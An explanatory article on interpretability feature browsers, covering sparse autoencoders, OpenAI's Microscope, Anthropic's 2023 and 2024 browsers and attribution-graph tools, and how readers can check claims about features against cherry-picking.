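# Publishing interactive feature browsers with interpretability papers so that readers can check the claims

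## Why interpretability papers publish browsers of features

A feature browser is a website that accompanies a research paper about the inside of a neural network. The paper describes a handful of the components its authors found, and the browser lets readers look up the rest, usually thousands and sometimes millions, along with the data behind the descriptions. These browsers are used in interpretability, the branch of AI research that tries to explain how a trained model arrives at its output, and more specifically in mechanistic interpretability, which breaks the model into parts a person can understand. OpenAI published an early browser for image models in 2020. Anthropic released browsers for language models in 2023 and 2024, and the public platform Neuronpedia now lets users search 50 million features and similar components.

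### Neurons, features and sparse autoencoders

A neural network turns its input into numbers and passes them through a series of layers. Each layer consists of many units called neurons, and each neuron computes a single number, its activation, from the numbers that reach it. A language model receives text as tokens (words or pieces of words), and every neuron has an activation at every token, high where it responds strongly and at or near zero where it does not respond. Researchers can record all of these activations, so an obvious way to study a network is to find out which inputs produce high activations in each neuron.

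Some neurons respond to one kind of input, while others respond to several unrelated kinds. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) described neurons in the image model InceptionV1 that respond to curves at one particular angle, and another that responds to dog heads in any pose. It also described a neuron that responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) reported a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests (the messages a web browser sends to a server) and Korean text. Researchers call neurons that respond to unrelated inputs polysemantic. An observer can learn very little from a high activation in such a neuron, because several unrelated inputs could have caused it.

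One suspected cause is superposition, in which a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept its own combination of neurons. This can work because most concepts are rare. For example, a passage is seldom both Korean and an HTTP request, so the neurons those concepts share seldom cause confusion. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Huben, Cunningham et al., 2024) also adopts this hypothesis.

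Training can also favour mixed neurons for a simpler reason, which Bricken and colleagues work through in a toy case. It has four kinds of input that are equally common and never occur together, each with its own correct next token, and a single neuron that is either on or off. If the neuron switches on for only one kind, the model predicts the next token perfectly for that kind and splits its prediction evenly among three tokens for the rest. Its average loss, the penalty that training reduces, is ¾ ln 3, or about 0.8. If the neuron mixes two kinds by switching on for both, the model always splits its prediction evenly between two tokens, and the loss is lower, at ln 2, or about 0.7.

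The way around polysemantic neurons is to stop treating the neuron as the unit. A layer with 512 neurons produces a list of 512 numbers at each token, which one can picture as a point in a space of 512 dimensions. A feature is a direction in that space that is meant to stand for one concept or pattern. To find such directions, researchers train a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network that rewrites the layer's activity as a sum of a few active features out of many:

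**x** ≈ **b** + Σᵢ fᵢ(**x**) **d**ᵢ

Here **x** is the list of neuron activations at one token, and **b** is a fixed offset, the same for every token. Each **d**ᵢ is the direction of feature number i, a list as long as **x** and of length 1 as a vector. The number fᵢ(**x**) is the activation of feature i at that token. The autoencoder computes it as

fᵢ(**x**) = ReLU(W(**x** − **b**) + **c**)ᵢ

where W is a table of learned weights, **c** is a second learned offset, and ReLU replaces every negative number with zero. Training penalises the squared difference between **x** and its reconstruction. It also penalises the sum of the feature activations, which pushes most of them to zero, so that only a few features are active at any one token. Bricken and colleagues trained autoencoders of this kind on 8 billion samples from a model with a single layer of 512 neurons. Their smallest had 512 features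 and their largest 131,072; they studied one with 4,096 most closely.

Training gives each feature a direction and an index number, but no name. A person (or, increasingly, a language model) then looks at the texts on which the feature is active and at its effect on the output, and concludes that it stands for, say, Arabic script. That conclusion is an interpretation, so a sceptical reader would want to check it.

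### The choice of features and the choice of texts

A paper has room for a few dozen examples. Bricken and colleagues examine four features in detail, which respond to Arabic script, DNA sequences, Hebrew and base64 (a way of writing binary data as text). These are about one in a thousand of the features in the autoencoder they studied most, and they say they "cherry-picked" the four because they were easier to analyse. Few authors are so frank about how they chose their examples. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, warned that relying on visualisations can lead researchers to pick flattering examples "intentionally or unintentionally".

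Authors choose which features to show and which texts to show for each feature, and each choice can mislead readers in a different way.

The choice of which features to show affects what readers believe about the whole set. In 2023, OpenAI used GPT-4 to write a short explanation for each of the 307,200 neurons in the older language model GPT-2 and to score each explanation by how well it predicted the neuron's actual activations. Just over 1,000 explanations, roughly one in three hundred, scored 0.8 or more, and the vast majority scored poorly. Printing only fifty of the best would have given readers a badly wrong idea of GPT-2, even if every statement in the paper were true. OpenAI instead published the explanations and scores for every neuron, with tools for viewing them.

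The choice of texts affects what a reader believes about a feature. Papers usually show top-activating examples, the texts in a dataset on which a feature responds most strongly. Bricken and colleagues consider this a weakness of their own earlier work, because many polysemantic neurons appear to have one meaning if one sees only their strongest examples, and the other meanings turn up at lower activations. OpenAI's scores have the same problem, since OpenAI says a score of 0.8 means that the explanation covers most of a neuron's top-activating behaviour. So a reader could draw a feature at random and still be misled by the texts shown, or see a fair sample of texts for a feature that is nothing like the others. A browser deals with both problems only if it includes every feature and draws texts from the whole range of activation.

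### From Microscope to language models

The practice of publishing everything goes back to work on image models. *Zoom In* (March 2020) made claims about individual neurons, for instance that one neuron in InceptionV1 recognises cars by combining wheels and windows. The essay linked that neuron, and three in the layer before it, to online pages where readers could explore the weights.

In mid-April 2020, OpenAI released a much larger resource, *Microscope* (The Next Web, *Check out these gorgeous visualizations of popular neural networks*, 2020). It contained visualisations of every significant layer and neuron in eight or nine widely studied vision models (the launch post gives both numbers), and each neuron had its own link.

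The launch post uses the car neuron to explain why a feature browser is useful. Suppose a researcher claims that neuron 4c:447 is a car detector built from a wheel detector, 4b:373, and a window detector, 4b:237. Anyone can open the three pages and see whether the pictures look like cars, wheels and windows. If the supposed wheel detector responds to something else, a reader can see within seconds that the claim is doubtful. The pictures don't show whether the car detector is built from the other two. To check that, a reader needs the weights that connect them, as shown on the pages that *Zoom In* had linked.

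OpenAI gave several reasons for the release, only one of which concerned checking. The team could now look up a neuron in seconds instead of minutes, which helped it make its own discoveries. Visualising a whole network could take hundreds of GPU hours, which many researchers could not afford. Links to neurons also allowed "immediate scrutiny" of research about them and made clear which of the five versions of InceptionV1 a colleague meant. The launch post is still online, but it is unclear whether the site it links to still works.

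Researchers at CSAIL, MIT's computer science laboratory, also published a catalogue similar to Microscope. It lists the units of a vision network with a label for each, such as "sky" or "veined", and a score for how much the unit's response overlaps with the labelled parts of images. On the page for one early layer, 13 of the 96 units pass the threshold for a label, and many of the scores are below 0.1 out of a maximum of 1. Papers seldom include results like these in their main illustrations.

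Chris Olah and Shan Carter, who both worked on Microscope, later helped write *Towards Monosemanticity* at Anthropic, and they seem to have brought the custom with them. The 2023 paper came with a browser for all the features in all of its autoencoders. The paper justifies the browser partly by arguing that no short summary could convey how varied the features are. It also answers the charge of cherry-picking directly by inviting readers to sort the features at random, obtain "an unbiased sample" and repeat the paper's assessment themselves.

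### The argument for looking at the data

The fullest defence of this way of working is an essay by two of the same authors, *Reflections on Qualitative Research* (Olah and Jermyn, 2024). They argue that interpretability is a young science and that habits from mature sciences can mislead its researchers. A mature field has measurements that everyone understands and usually only a few hypotheses to decide between, so a single well-chosen number can settle a question. In a young field, nobody knows yet which hypotheses to consider. They give the example of a physicist in the 1800s trying to explain the Sun's energy, who could not have tested for nuclear reactions because nobody had conceived of them.

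Single numbers also hide structure. The essay cites Anscombe's quartet, four small datasets that have the same mean, standard deviation and correlation but look very different when plotted. Olah and Jermyn are especially wary of papers that define a metric, assert that it tracks some property, and then measure it carefully, because careful measurement doesn't show that the assertion is true. Summary statistics had misled their own team in this way until someone looked at the features.

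One suggested reason summary statistics are so widely used is that the standard tools of scientific communication, especially line plots, need a single number as input. Another is that a familiar format is easy to defend. A model's features are too numerous and detailed for a line plot, so researchers have to build their own interfaces, often interactive ones, much as early chemists had to make their own glassware.

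Olah and Jermyn propose that an observation can be trusted without a statistical test if it shows what they call the signal of structure. This is a pattern too complex to be noise, a product of the instrument or a trace of some other source, so it must reflect something in the object under study, even if nobody yet understands what. When Robert Hooke saw cells through a microscope in the seventeenth century, the detail was too orderly to have come from a flaw in the lens. Olah and Jermyn place the weights between curve detectors in InceptionV1 in the same class. They write that findings like these are notable "even if they're cherry picked". Cells would be just as real if Hooke had examined hundreds of dull specimens without mentioning them.

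A few detailed examples seem enough to support a claim that something exists, but not much more. One clean Arabic-script feature shows that an autoencoder can find such a feature, but not that the typical feature is equally clean. To judge that, a reader needs to know about the features that weren't chosen as examples. Bricken and colleagues call their four detailed cases an existence proof and take up the remaining features separately. The main reason to publish a complete browser, rather than a good set of figures, is to let readers check claims about the typical feature.

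A more basic objection is that people readily see patterns in artefacts. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its title from a 2009 experiment in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. The standard analysis at the time made many comparisons without correcting for their number, so it found spots in the salmon's brain that appeared to respond to the photographs. The paper collects cases in which interpretability methods, including SAEs, yield plausible explanations even for networks with random weights. The overview of *Foundations of Interpretability* (2026), a workshop at IPAM, a mathematics institute in Los Angeles, also lists human bias among the lessons the field has had to learn.

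Olah and Jermyn concede that it is "exceedingly easy to fool oneself" with qualitative research, and they give a counterexample to their own criterion, the signal of structure. Some saliency maps, which are meant to show which parts of an image mattered to a model's output, look strikingly structured, but most of that structure comes from the original image, so it can't show that the maps are accurate. The same worry applies to feature browsers, because the texts they display come from a dataset with plenty of its own structure. Bricken and colleagues acknowledge that an autoencoder picks up properties of the data as well as the model. Their best reply is that the autoencoder isn't given a feature's effects on the model's output during training, so any agreement between those effects and the feature's label must come from the model.

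Browsing also has a version of the problem shown by the dead salmon fMRI study, where a search through enough results turns up some that look meaningful by chance. A reader who clicks through thousands of features until one looks remarkable has selected examples just as the paper did, though by a different taste. Readers can avoid this by drawing features at random, but they have to choose to do so.

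Leavitt and Morcos go further, arguing that anecdotal inspection of visualisations does not scale and that verification often requires quantities. They disagree with Olah and Jermyn about whether the field has metrics worth trusting. In 2023 it apparently did not. Bricken and colleagues tried an information-based measure of autoencoder quality, found that it did not generally track how interpretable the features seemed, and concluded that they trusted no metric above human judgment. The standard scores have not obviously become more trustworthy since, judging only by the title of the 2025 paper *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. Distrust of the metrics is a reason to inspect features carefully, but it does not make the inspection reliable.

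### Custom and requirement

Publishing a browser is a norm only in that some prominent groups do it and have given public reasons for it. The conferences where interpretability researchers present their work ask for other things. The Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop (2025) at NeurIPS, one of the largest machine learning conferences, asked authors to argue convincingly that their paper furthers the field. BlackboxNLP's *Call for Papers* (2026), for a long-running workshop on the analysis of language models, does not ask for a browser, though it welcomes visualisation tools as a topic and adds a special track on reproducibility, where the organisers encourage comparisons with random baselines.

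General machine learning conferences ask for code and data at most, and often don't require even those. AISTATS, a conference on AI and statistics, requires a reproducibility checklist in its 2026 instructions but makes links to code and datasets optional. Even for its reproducibility track, NeurIPS only "strongly recommended" in 2026 that authors share their code. OpenAI and Anthropic presented their browsers as a help to other researchers and to readers, and did not mention any company rule requiring them to publish one.

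In *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable*, Lan, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) observe that the field has no widely enforced standards for auditing experiments. They list cherry-picking as a common pitfall and propose evaluating on random or full slices of the data and reporting the negative cases. The random sort in the 2023 browser can be read as an early form of that remedy, which fits what its authors wrote. The description fits Microscope less well, because scrutiny was only one of its purposes, and it hardly fits the interfaces Olah and Jermyn defend in their essay, which are mainly tools for the researchers themselves. The remedy also requires authors to run the evaluation and report the failures, whereas a browser leaves much of that work to its users. Anthropic's next large SAE paper also came with a browser, but Stephen Casper, a critic of the field's standards of evidence,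 still found mostly illustrative examples and "cherry-picked proofs of concept" when he reviewed it in *EIS XIII* (2024). He objected that such examples do not show that SAEs help anyone diagnose or debug a model, and a complete list of features would not have answered that objection.

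## How a reader checks a claim in Anthropic's 2023 and 2024 feature browsers

Anthropic published the browser for *Towards Monosemanticity* in October 2023. It covers every feature in 90 dictionaries, each of which is the set of features that one autoencoder learns in one training run. Bricken and colleagues trained the dictionaries on two small language models, A and B, which differ only in the random numbers that training started from. Each feature has an address, so A/1/3450 is feature number 3450 from run 1 on model A. Readers can also inspect individual neurons for comparison, at addresses such as A/neurons/489. Anthropic also published the features of a copy of the model with shuffled weights.

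Besides the feature pages, the browser has a view of 25 texts that shows every feature active at each token. It also has a map that places similar features near each other. The map contains the 4,096 features of A/1, the paper's main dictionary, and the 512 features of A/0, a smaller one.

### The parts of a feature page

A feature page shows texts that activate the feature and highlights in orange the tokens where it is active. The texts come from equal intervals of the range between zero and the feature's maximum activation. Interval 0 contains the strongest examples, and activations in interval 5 are about half as strong. A reader can start with the strongest examples and work down to the weak ones.

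The page also shows which output tokens the feature makes more or less likely. Bricken and colleagues calculate this by multiplying the feature's direction by the model weights that lead from the layer to the output. The method works well here because the model has only one layer, so a feature's effect on the output is roughly proportional to its activation. The calculation could still exaggerate a feature's importance. For example, if the feature is active only where other features make the same tokens extremely unlikely, it has little influence on the model's predictions.

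Ablation tests the effect on real text. The researchers run the model on a text as far as the layer in question and compute the feature's activation at each token. They then remove the feature's contribution by replacing **x**, the list of neuron activations, with

**x** − fᵢ(**x**) **d**ᵢ

at every token, and run the rest of the model. Finally, they compare the probability of each token in the text with and without the feature. A blue underline marks a token that the feature helped the model to predict, and a red underline marks one that it made harder to predict. Since the model always predicts the next token, a feature that is active on one word often produces an underline beneath the following word. The browser has ablations for every feature.

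Readers can search the features and order them randomly, by maximum activation, or by density, which is the share of tokens on which a feature is active.

### Checking the Arabic-script feature

Bricken and colleagues say that A/1/3450 represents Arabic script, which Farsi and Urdu also use. A reader can check this quickly from the top intervals on its page, even without knowing any of these languages. The lower intervals are more mixed, and the reader would need a measurement to know by how much.

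For that, Bricken and colleagues needed an automatic way to decide whether a string of text, s, is in Arabic script. They used the score

log( P(s | Arabic) / P(s) ) = log( P(Arabic | s) / P(Arabic) )

which is high when s is much more likely in Arabic script than in the dataset as a whole. The right-hand side follows from Bayes' rule and is easier to estimate, because Arabic characters have their own blocks in Unicode, the standard numbering of characters. A string made up entirely of those characters gets a probability P(Arabic | s) of 1, and a string with any other character in it gets one in ten billion.

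By this measure, Arabic script makes up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the feature is active. A token on which the feature is active is about 620 times as likely to be Arabic as a random token (0.81 ÷ 0.0013). The Arabic share rises from 25% where the feature is barely active, which is still about 190 times the base rate, to 98% at activations above 5. The true shares may be slightly higher, since the score counts punctuation shared by several scripts as non-Arabic.

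These figures measure specificity, or how often the concept is present when the feature is active. A reader can't reproduce the 81% by counting Arabic texts on the feature page, because the page samples each activation interval separately, regardless of how many activations fall in that interval. A reader can still use the page to confirm the trend from weak to strong activations and see what the non-Arabic texts are.

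Sensitivity, how often the feature is active when the concept is present, is harder to judge. A reader can look for Arabic tokens without an orange background, where the feature is inactive. In their random examples, Bricken and colleagues found five places where A/1/3450 is inactive on the prefix "al-", the Arabic equivalent of "the". A view of all the features active on the text shows that another feature, A/1/3134, is active in exactly those places, which explains the gap. Similarly, when the model splits a character into two tokens, A/1/3450 typically responds only to the last token, while A/1/3399 responds to the first. Despite these gaps, the activation of A/1/3450 has a correlation of 0.74 with the Arabic score over 40 million tokens.

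The label "Arabic script" correctly describes the text that activates feature A/1/3450, but it is too broad because the feature doesn't activate on all Arabic script. Someone who used this feature alone to detect Arabic text would miss some of the most common tokens in the language.

The feature's effects agree with its label. The tokens it promotes most are Arabic characters and fragments that begin the encoding of Arabic characters. In one short text where the feature is active throughout, ablating it made all the Arabic tokens harder to predict and the full stop easier, which makes sense because other scripts use full stops too. Bricken and colleagues also held the feature at its maximum while the model continued a list of numbers, and they report that the output fitted their interpretation. That experiment requires the model itself, so readers of the browser have to take the result on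 trust.

A reader can also check whether the Arabic feature, A/1/3450, merely duplicates a single neuron. The neuron with the most similar activity, A/neurons/489, responds to a mixture of non-English languages, and Arabic makes up only a small fraction of its examples. Model B does contain a close match, feature B/1/1334, whose activations have a correlation of 0.91 with those of A/1/3450.

Arabic is an unusually easy case because a computer can recognise the script. Bricken and colleagues say a similar score would be difficult to define for most features, such as one for text about fantasy games. Simple scores can also be wrong. For their DNA feature, A/1/2937, the score accepts only strings of the letters A, T, C and G, so it rejects sequences with spaces, like "TGG AGT". The researchers read a grid of examples and found that the text was DNA in all but two of the cases where the feature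 and the score disagreed, so the score alone would have wrongly counted those examples against the feature.

### From one feature to the typical feature

To assess the rest of the features, Adam Jermyn, one of the authors, blindly scored 412 activation intervals from a random set of 162 features and neurons. The scoring scheme gives up to 3 points for confidence in an interpretation, 5 for how well the strongly activating tokens fit it, 3 for how well the promoted output tokens fit it, and 3 for how specific it is. It gives one more point if some output tokens don't fit but their effects are clearly separate in size from those that do. That point can't be combined with full marks for the output tokens, so the maximum is 14.

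The median feature interval scored 12, while the median neuron scored 0, which means that Jermyn couldn't form any hypothesis about it. In an automated test, Anthropic's language model Claude was given a written explanation of each feature and judged whether the feature would promote a given output token. Claude was right 74% of the time for features, compared with 58% for neurons and 50% for guessing.

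The manual result is striking, but it rests on the judgment of one person, who also helped design the scoring scheme. The blinding may also have been imperfect, because someone who has looked at many features can probably recognise one by how tidy its examples are. These are good reasons for readers to accept the invitation to sort the features at random and repeat the scoring.

A reader can use a small random sample to limit how many features could plausibly lack a clear meaning. Suppose a reader draws 30 features at random and finds a clear meaning in every one. If a share p of all the features had no clear meaning, the chance of this result would be (1 − p)³⁰, which falls to 5% when p is about 0.095. The reader can therefore say, with 95% confidence, that fewer than about 10% of the features have no clear meaning. If one of the 30 had no clear meaning, the limit would rise to about 15%.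 To lower it to 1%, the reader would have to find a clear meaning in every one of about 300 features, which would take 25 hours at five minutes each.

Checking the claim that the typical feature is interpretable takes less evidence. If only half of the features were interpretable, a reader would find 20 or more interpretable ones in a sample of 30 slightly less than 5% of the time, so a reader who finds 20 can reject that possibility at the 5% significance level.

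All of these limits depend on which features are in the pool. Bricken and colleagues left 460 of the 4,096 features in A/1 out of their analysis. Of these, 168 were never active in 100 million examples, and the other 292 were active on fewer than one example in a million and behaved oddly in other ways. If a reader leaves out the same features and finds no failures in 30, the 10% limit on the failure rate applies only to the remaining features. Counting every omitted feature as a failure would raise the limit for the whole dictionary to about 20%, which would still support the claim about the typical feature but would be too high to support a claim that nearly all features are interpretable.

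### Features of a closed model

In *Scaling Monosemanticity* (May 2024), Templeton, Conerly and colleagues at Anthropic applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model whose weights are not public. They trained three autoencoders on the model's middle layer, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features.

Templeton and colleagues illustrate each feature they discuss with a few texts picked from the 20 that activate it most strongly. Clicking on the feature's ID brings up a larger, random sample. A careful reader needs this sample to assess even the features discussed in the paper.

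The strongest activations of the best-known feature in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, 34M/31164353, are nearly all on references to the Golden Gate Bridge, while weaker ones include other bridges, monuments and tourist attractions. Templeton and colleagues had Claude 3 Opus, a larger model, rate about 1,000 activations from 0 (irrelevant to the label) to 3 (a clean match), and the strong activations scored well. In *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, a post on the forum LessWrong, an outside researcher argued from the same ratings that the median text on which the feature is active has nothing to do with the bridge. This is easy to miss on the feature page, which shows examples from evenly spaced intervals of activation strength but not the share of activations in each interval. The researcher suggested adding that figure.

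Templeton and colleagues argue that the largest activations affect the model most and that very weak ones probably mean little. This is a reasonable defence of using the label to describe the feature's main effect. But it doesn't help a reader who wants to know what Claude is processing whenever the feature is active, because most of its activations are weak.

The example texts come from The Pile and Common Crawl, two public research datasets, not Anthropic's internal training data. They also include none of the conversations between a human and an assistant that Anthropic used to finish training Claude. Templeton and colleagues warn that the examples may therefore not clearly show what conversation-related features do. For example, one feature in their appendix is labeled "the concept of AI systems having capabilities like answering follow-up questions". A reader can see how it responds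 to web pages, but not whether it responds the same way when Claude is talking to a user. The image examples are even weaker evidence. The researchers picked them by hand, mostly from Wikimedia Commons, so they show that a feature can respond to pictures but not how reliably it does.

Some of the most persuasive tests in the paper used inputs that the researchers wrote themselves. After seeing that feature 1M/1013764 was active on a misspelt variable name in Python, they tested the obvious explanations. The feature was also active on similar mistakes in two other programming languages but inactive on the same misspelling in ordinary English, which ruled out both a Python-specific feature and a general detector of typing errors. It also responded to division by zero, which involves no misspelling. They concluded that it represents a broad variety of errors in code. When they gave Claude correct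 code and set the feature to three times its maximum, Claude produced a false error message. Outsiders can look for counterexamples in the random sample but cannot run new tests like these on Claude's features.

Sensitivity is especially hard to check without the model. Templeton and colleagues say they struggled to measure it themselves because it is hard to generate text about a concept in an unbiased way. As a basic check, they gave Claude the first sentence of Wikipedia's article on the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages, and the bridge feature had the highest average activation each time. This result is encouraging for that one feature, but it is far from a general measurement of sensitivity.

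The share of features that the 2024 browser covers is also unclear. A random draw from a browser supports conclusions only about the features that have pages, and if the researchers had chosen those, the calculation for 30 features would not extend to the rest. OpenAI was more explicit about the feature browser it released in June 2024. Willison (2024), a software blogger, quotes its notice: "Only 65536 features available." According to the same notice, the texts come from The Pile instead of OpenAI's internal training data. The nominal totals for Claude are misleading in any case, since about 65% of the 34 million features in the largest autoencoder were inactive across a sample of 10 million tokens, which leaves about 12 million.

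One attempted check failed for lack of access. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* examines whether autoencoders find the same features consistently, using the safety-related features listed in the appendix of *Scaling Monosemanticity*. By its count, only 7 of the 22 features listed for the smallest autoencoder reappeared in some form among those listed for the largest. A commenter objected that the list was not meant to be exhaustive, and was 80% confident that at least some of the missing features could be found on a map of the largest autoencoder, but added that nobody could settle the matter without Anthropic's support. The objection seems right, so the count is weak evidence either way.

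The paper is easier to preserve than its browser. The version that Templeton and colleagues posted on arXiv in May 2026 replaces the interactive figures with static images. It keeps the printed examples, the feature IDs and the instruction to click on an ID for a random sample, and its title page points to the web version. The random samples are on Anthropic's website, so if the website disappeared, readers would have only the selected examples.

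Compared with the 2023 release, readers of the 2024 paper lose several checks:

- They can't test a claim about the typical feature by drawing from a complete dictionary, because they don't know how much of each dictionary the browser covers.
- They can't look up the effect of ablating any feature they like. Templeton and colleagues report ablations for a few example prompts.
- They can't see how features respond to the data the model learned from. Models A and B learned from The Pile, which is public, whereas Claude's training data is not.
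- They can't look for the same feature in a second copy of the model with a different random start, as they can with A/1/3450 and B/1/1334.
- They can't train an equivalent model and start again. Bricken and colleagues published the size, data and training recipe of theirs, and Neel Nanda, an outside researcher, reported a similar result on another one-layer model.

Templeton and colleagues write that Claude 3 Sonnet is proprietary "for both safety and competitive reasons". For these reasons, they withheld the model's size, left the units off some plots and used a simplified tokenizer, the component that divides text into tokens. The simplified tokenizer affects what readers can check, because the exact division into tokens explained some of the gaps in the Arabic-script feature. They do not say which details they withheld for safety and which for competitive reasons.

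## Attribution graphs and the open tools that let readers make their own

A feature page can show that a feature responds to text about Texas, but not whether the model used that feature to answer a question about Dallas. Anthropic developed attribution graphs to study such questions. Each graph is a diagram of the estimated influence of features on each other and on the output for one prompt. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025) describes the method, and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) applies it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, then Anthropic's lightweight commercial model. Both papers appeared in March 2025 with interactive graphs. In May, Anthropic released tools for making graphs of open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download.

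### Building a graph

Language models contain attention layers, which move information from one token to another, and multi-layer perceptron (MLP) layers, which process the information at each token with large numbers of neurons. Each layer adds its result to a list of numbers kept for each token, called the residual stream, which later layers read.

A sparse autoencoder describes a model's activity at one point, while a transcoder uses sparse features to predict an MLP layer's output from its input. Researchers can replace the MLP layer with the transcoder and follow the calculation from feature to feature. Ameisen and colleagues used a cross-layer transcoder. Each of its features takes its input from the residual stream at a single layer, and helps to predict the MLP output there and at every later layer. Their largest one for Haiku had 30 million features.

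The imitation is far from perfect. When they replaced all the MLP layers of an 18-layer research model, the most likely next token stayed the same in only about half of their test cases. (They tested on tokens that the original model predicted correctly with less than 80% confidence.)

To explain a particular prompt, the method therefore adds error nodes, which supply whatever the transcoder missed. It also keeps the attention patterns, which determine how much each token draws on earlier ones, at their values from the original run. With these corrections, the output on that prompt exactly matches the real model's, though the steps that lead to it may still differ.

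Fixing the attention patterns and a few scaling factors also makes the direct effect of one feature on another linear. The edge from a source feature s to a target t is

A(s → t) = a(s) × w(s → t)

where a(s) is the activation of the source and w(s → t) is the amount that one unit of it adds to the target's input, summed over every route through the residual stream and the fixed attention patterns. All the edges into a feature add up to its total input. If the total exceeds the feature's threshold, it becomes the feature's activation; otherwise the activation is zero.

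In an example graph with invented numbers, the first of three nodes is a "Dallas" feature with an activation of 4. The second is a "Texas" feature whose only input is the "Dallas" feature, and the third is the model's score for the output "Austin".

| Edge | Activation of source | Weight | Value of edge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dallas → Texas | 4 | 0.5 | 2 |
| Texas → Austin | 2 | 1.5 | 3 |
| Dallas → Austin | 4 | 0.25 | 1 |

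The features give "Austin" a score of 4. If the real model's score is 5, an error node supplies the missing 1. The graph predicts that ablating the Texas feature will lower the score from 5 to 2, and that ablating the Dallas feature will lower it to 1, because the Texas feature then loses its input as well. Both predictions assume the error stays constant. If the part the transcoder missed also depends on Dallas, the real score will fall further than the graph predicts.

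A real graph can have millions of edges even for a short prompt, so the software prunes it. It takes the absolute value of every edge and scales the edges into each node so that they sum to 1. The influence of a path is the product of its edges, and the influence of one node on another is the sum over all paths between them:

B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I

where A is now the table of scaled edges and I is the identity matrix. In the example, Dallas has an influence on "Austin" of 1/5 directly and 3/5 through Texas, or 4/5 in total, and the error node has the remaining 1/5. By default, the software keeps the nodes that account for about 80% of the influence on the output. This cuts the number of nodes roughly tenfold and the number of edges roughly 500-fold.

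Pruning makes a graph readable but less complete. Ameisen and colleagues measure completeness as the share of the input to important nodes that comes from the features and tokens still in the graph. For a prompt that abbreviates "International Advanced Security Group", completeness was 0.87 for a graph with 236 nodes, 0.70 for the default graph with 55, and 0.58 for one with 27.

### The published graphs of Claude 3.5 Haiku

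Lindsey and colleagues' introductory example is the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which Haiku completes with "Austin". The graph contains a path from Dallas features through Texas features to features that promote "Austin", and a shortcut that bypasses the Texas features. Readers can hover over a node to see texts that activate the feature, follow its edges in both directions, and build a smaller graph from the nodes they select. As in 2024, the texts come from public datasets, but the datasets now include conversations with AI assistants, which fills one of the gaps in the earlier browser.

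The simplified diagrams in the papers depend on a lot of manual work. The researchers wrote labels after reading the feature pages, sometimes starting from an automated label, and generally found human labels more reliable. They also combined features with similar roles into groups called supernodes. In an acronym graph, for example, they grouped three features that respond to the word "digital" in different contexts, because only the initial D matters there. Ameisen and colleagues tried to automate the grouping, but no method produced all the groups they needed. They did not measure how coherent the groups are and left that for readers to judge.

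The interactive graphs let readers inspect the individual features grouped under a label, which is worth doing. In a graph about Michael Jordan, one feature in the group that represents him responds more strongly to the word "synergy" than to his name. Ameisen and colleagues included it deliberately because its response to Jordan was relevant to the prompt, but readers couldn't guess from the group's label that it responds more strongly to "synergy".

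Even experts can mislabel a feature when they rely on reading example texts. Addition is a rare case where researchers can measure this problem, because they can test a feature on all 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100. When Ameisen and colleagues did this, they found that they had mislabelled numerous features. For example, they had thought one feature detected sums ending in 5, but it actually responds to adding a number ending in 6 to a number ending in 9.

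Lindsey and colleagues also pruned the Haiku graphs an extra time, after marking key nodes to keep, and merged the error nodes at each token into one. Readers can check the evidence for the path in the diagram, but they may not find a competing path that the researchers removed.

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that the method gave them "satisfying insight" for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they describe their case studies as successes from a biased sample. Even in the study of rhyming poems, they found features for planned rhyme words in only about half of the poems. *Circuit Tracing* partly offsets this selection by including 50 randomly chosen features from each model and a random sample of graphs. But the random graphs are of the 18-layer research model, so readers can learn little from them about a typical graph of Haiku.

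The best evidence for the Dallas example comes from experiments on Haiku itself. Suppressing the Dallas features made the model name other state capitals. Replacing the Texas features with California features, found using a prompt about Oakland, made it answer "Sacramento". The researchers chose the labels and groups before measuring these effects, so they couldn't change a group to suit the result. Outsiders can't check the results or the order in which the researchers did the work.

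### Making and testing a graph

Anthropic announced the public tools on 29 May 2025 in *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools*. Michael Hanna and Mateusz Piotrowski, members of its Fellows programme, wrote a software library called circuit-tracer, and Decode Research, the organisation behind Neuronpedia, built the web interface. The tools first supported Google's Gemma-2-2b and Meta's Llama-3.2-1b. The Gemma graphs use transcoders that Google DeepMind had already trained, so users don't have to train their own. Ameisen and colleagues estimate that training a cross-layer transcoder with 2 million features for Gemma-2-2b would take about 210 hours on one H100 GPU, and that training one with 5 million features for the 9-billion-parameter version would take about 3,800 hours.

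A reader who wants to test the Dallas result on Gemma can proceed as follows:

1. Type "The state containing Dallas has its capital in" into Neuronpedia and generate a graph. According to Lin (2025), in *Circuit Tracer + New Auto-Interp Method*, this takes a few seconds.
2. Click on the influential nodes and compare their labels with their example texts. A language model writes the labels, and some are wrong.
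3. Group the features that seem to represent Texas and save the result, which has a link that others can open.
4. Write down a prediction, for instance that suppressing the Texas features will make "Austin" less likely but leave "capital" features largely unchanged.
5. Use *circuit-tracer* to set the Texas features to new values, run the model and compare the output.
6. Do the same to unrelated features that are equally active, to rule out that any disturbance of this size would have the same effect.

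Some predictions are almost certain to hold. If the Dallas features have a direct edge to the Texas features, suppressing Dallas will lower Texas nearly automatically, because the experiment reuses the weights from which the software calculated the edge. Ameisen and colleagues therefore regard the effects further along the path as the real test, such as whether "Austin" becomes less likely.

The reader should also choose the strength and layers of the intervention in advance. Ameisen and colleagues usually tried several ranges of layers and used the one with the largest effect. They also often had to set features to a negative multiple of their original value, because setting them to zero changed the output too little. They give reasons for this, such as that a group of features captures only part of a mechanism, but choosing the settings after seeing their effects makes it easier to get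 a confirming result.

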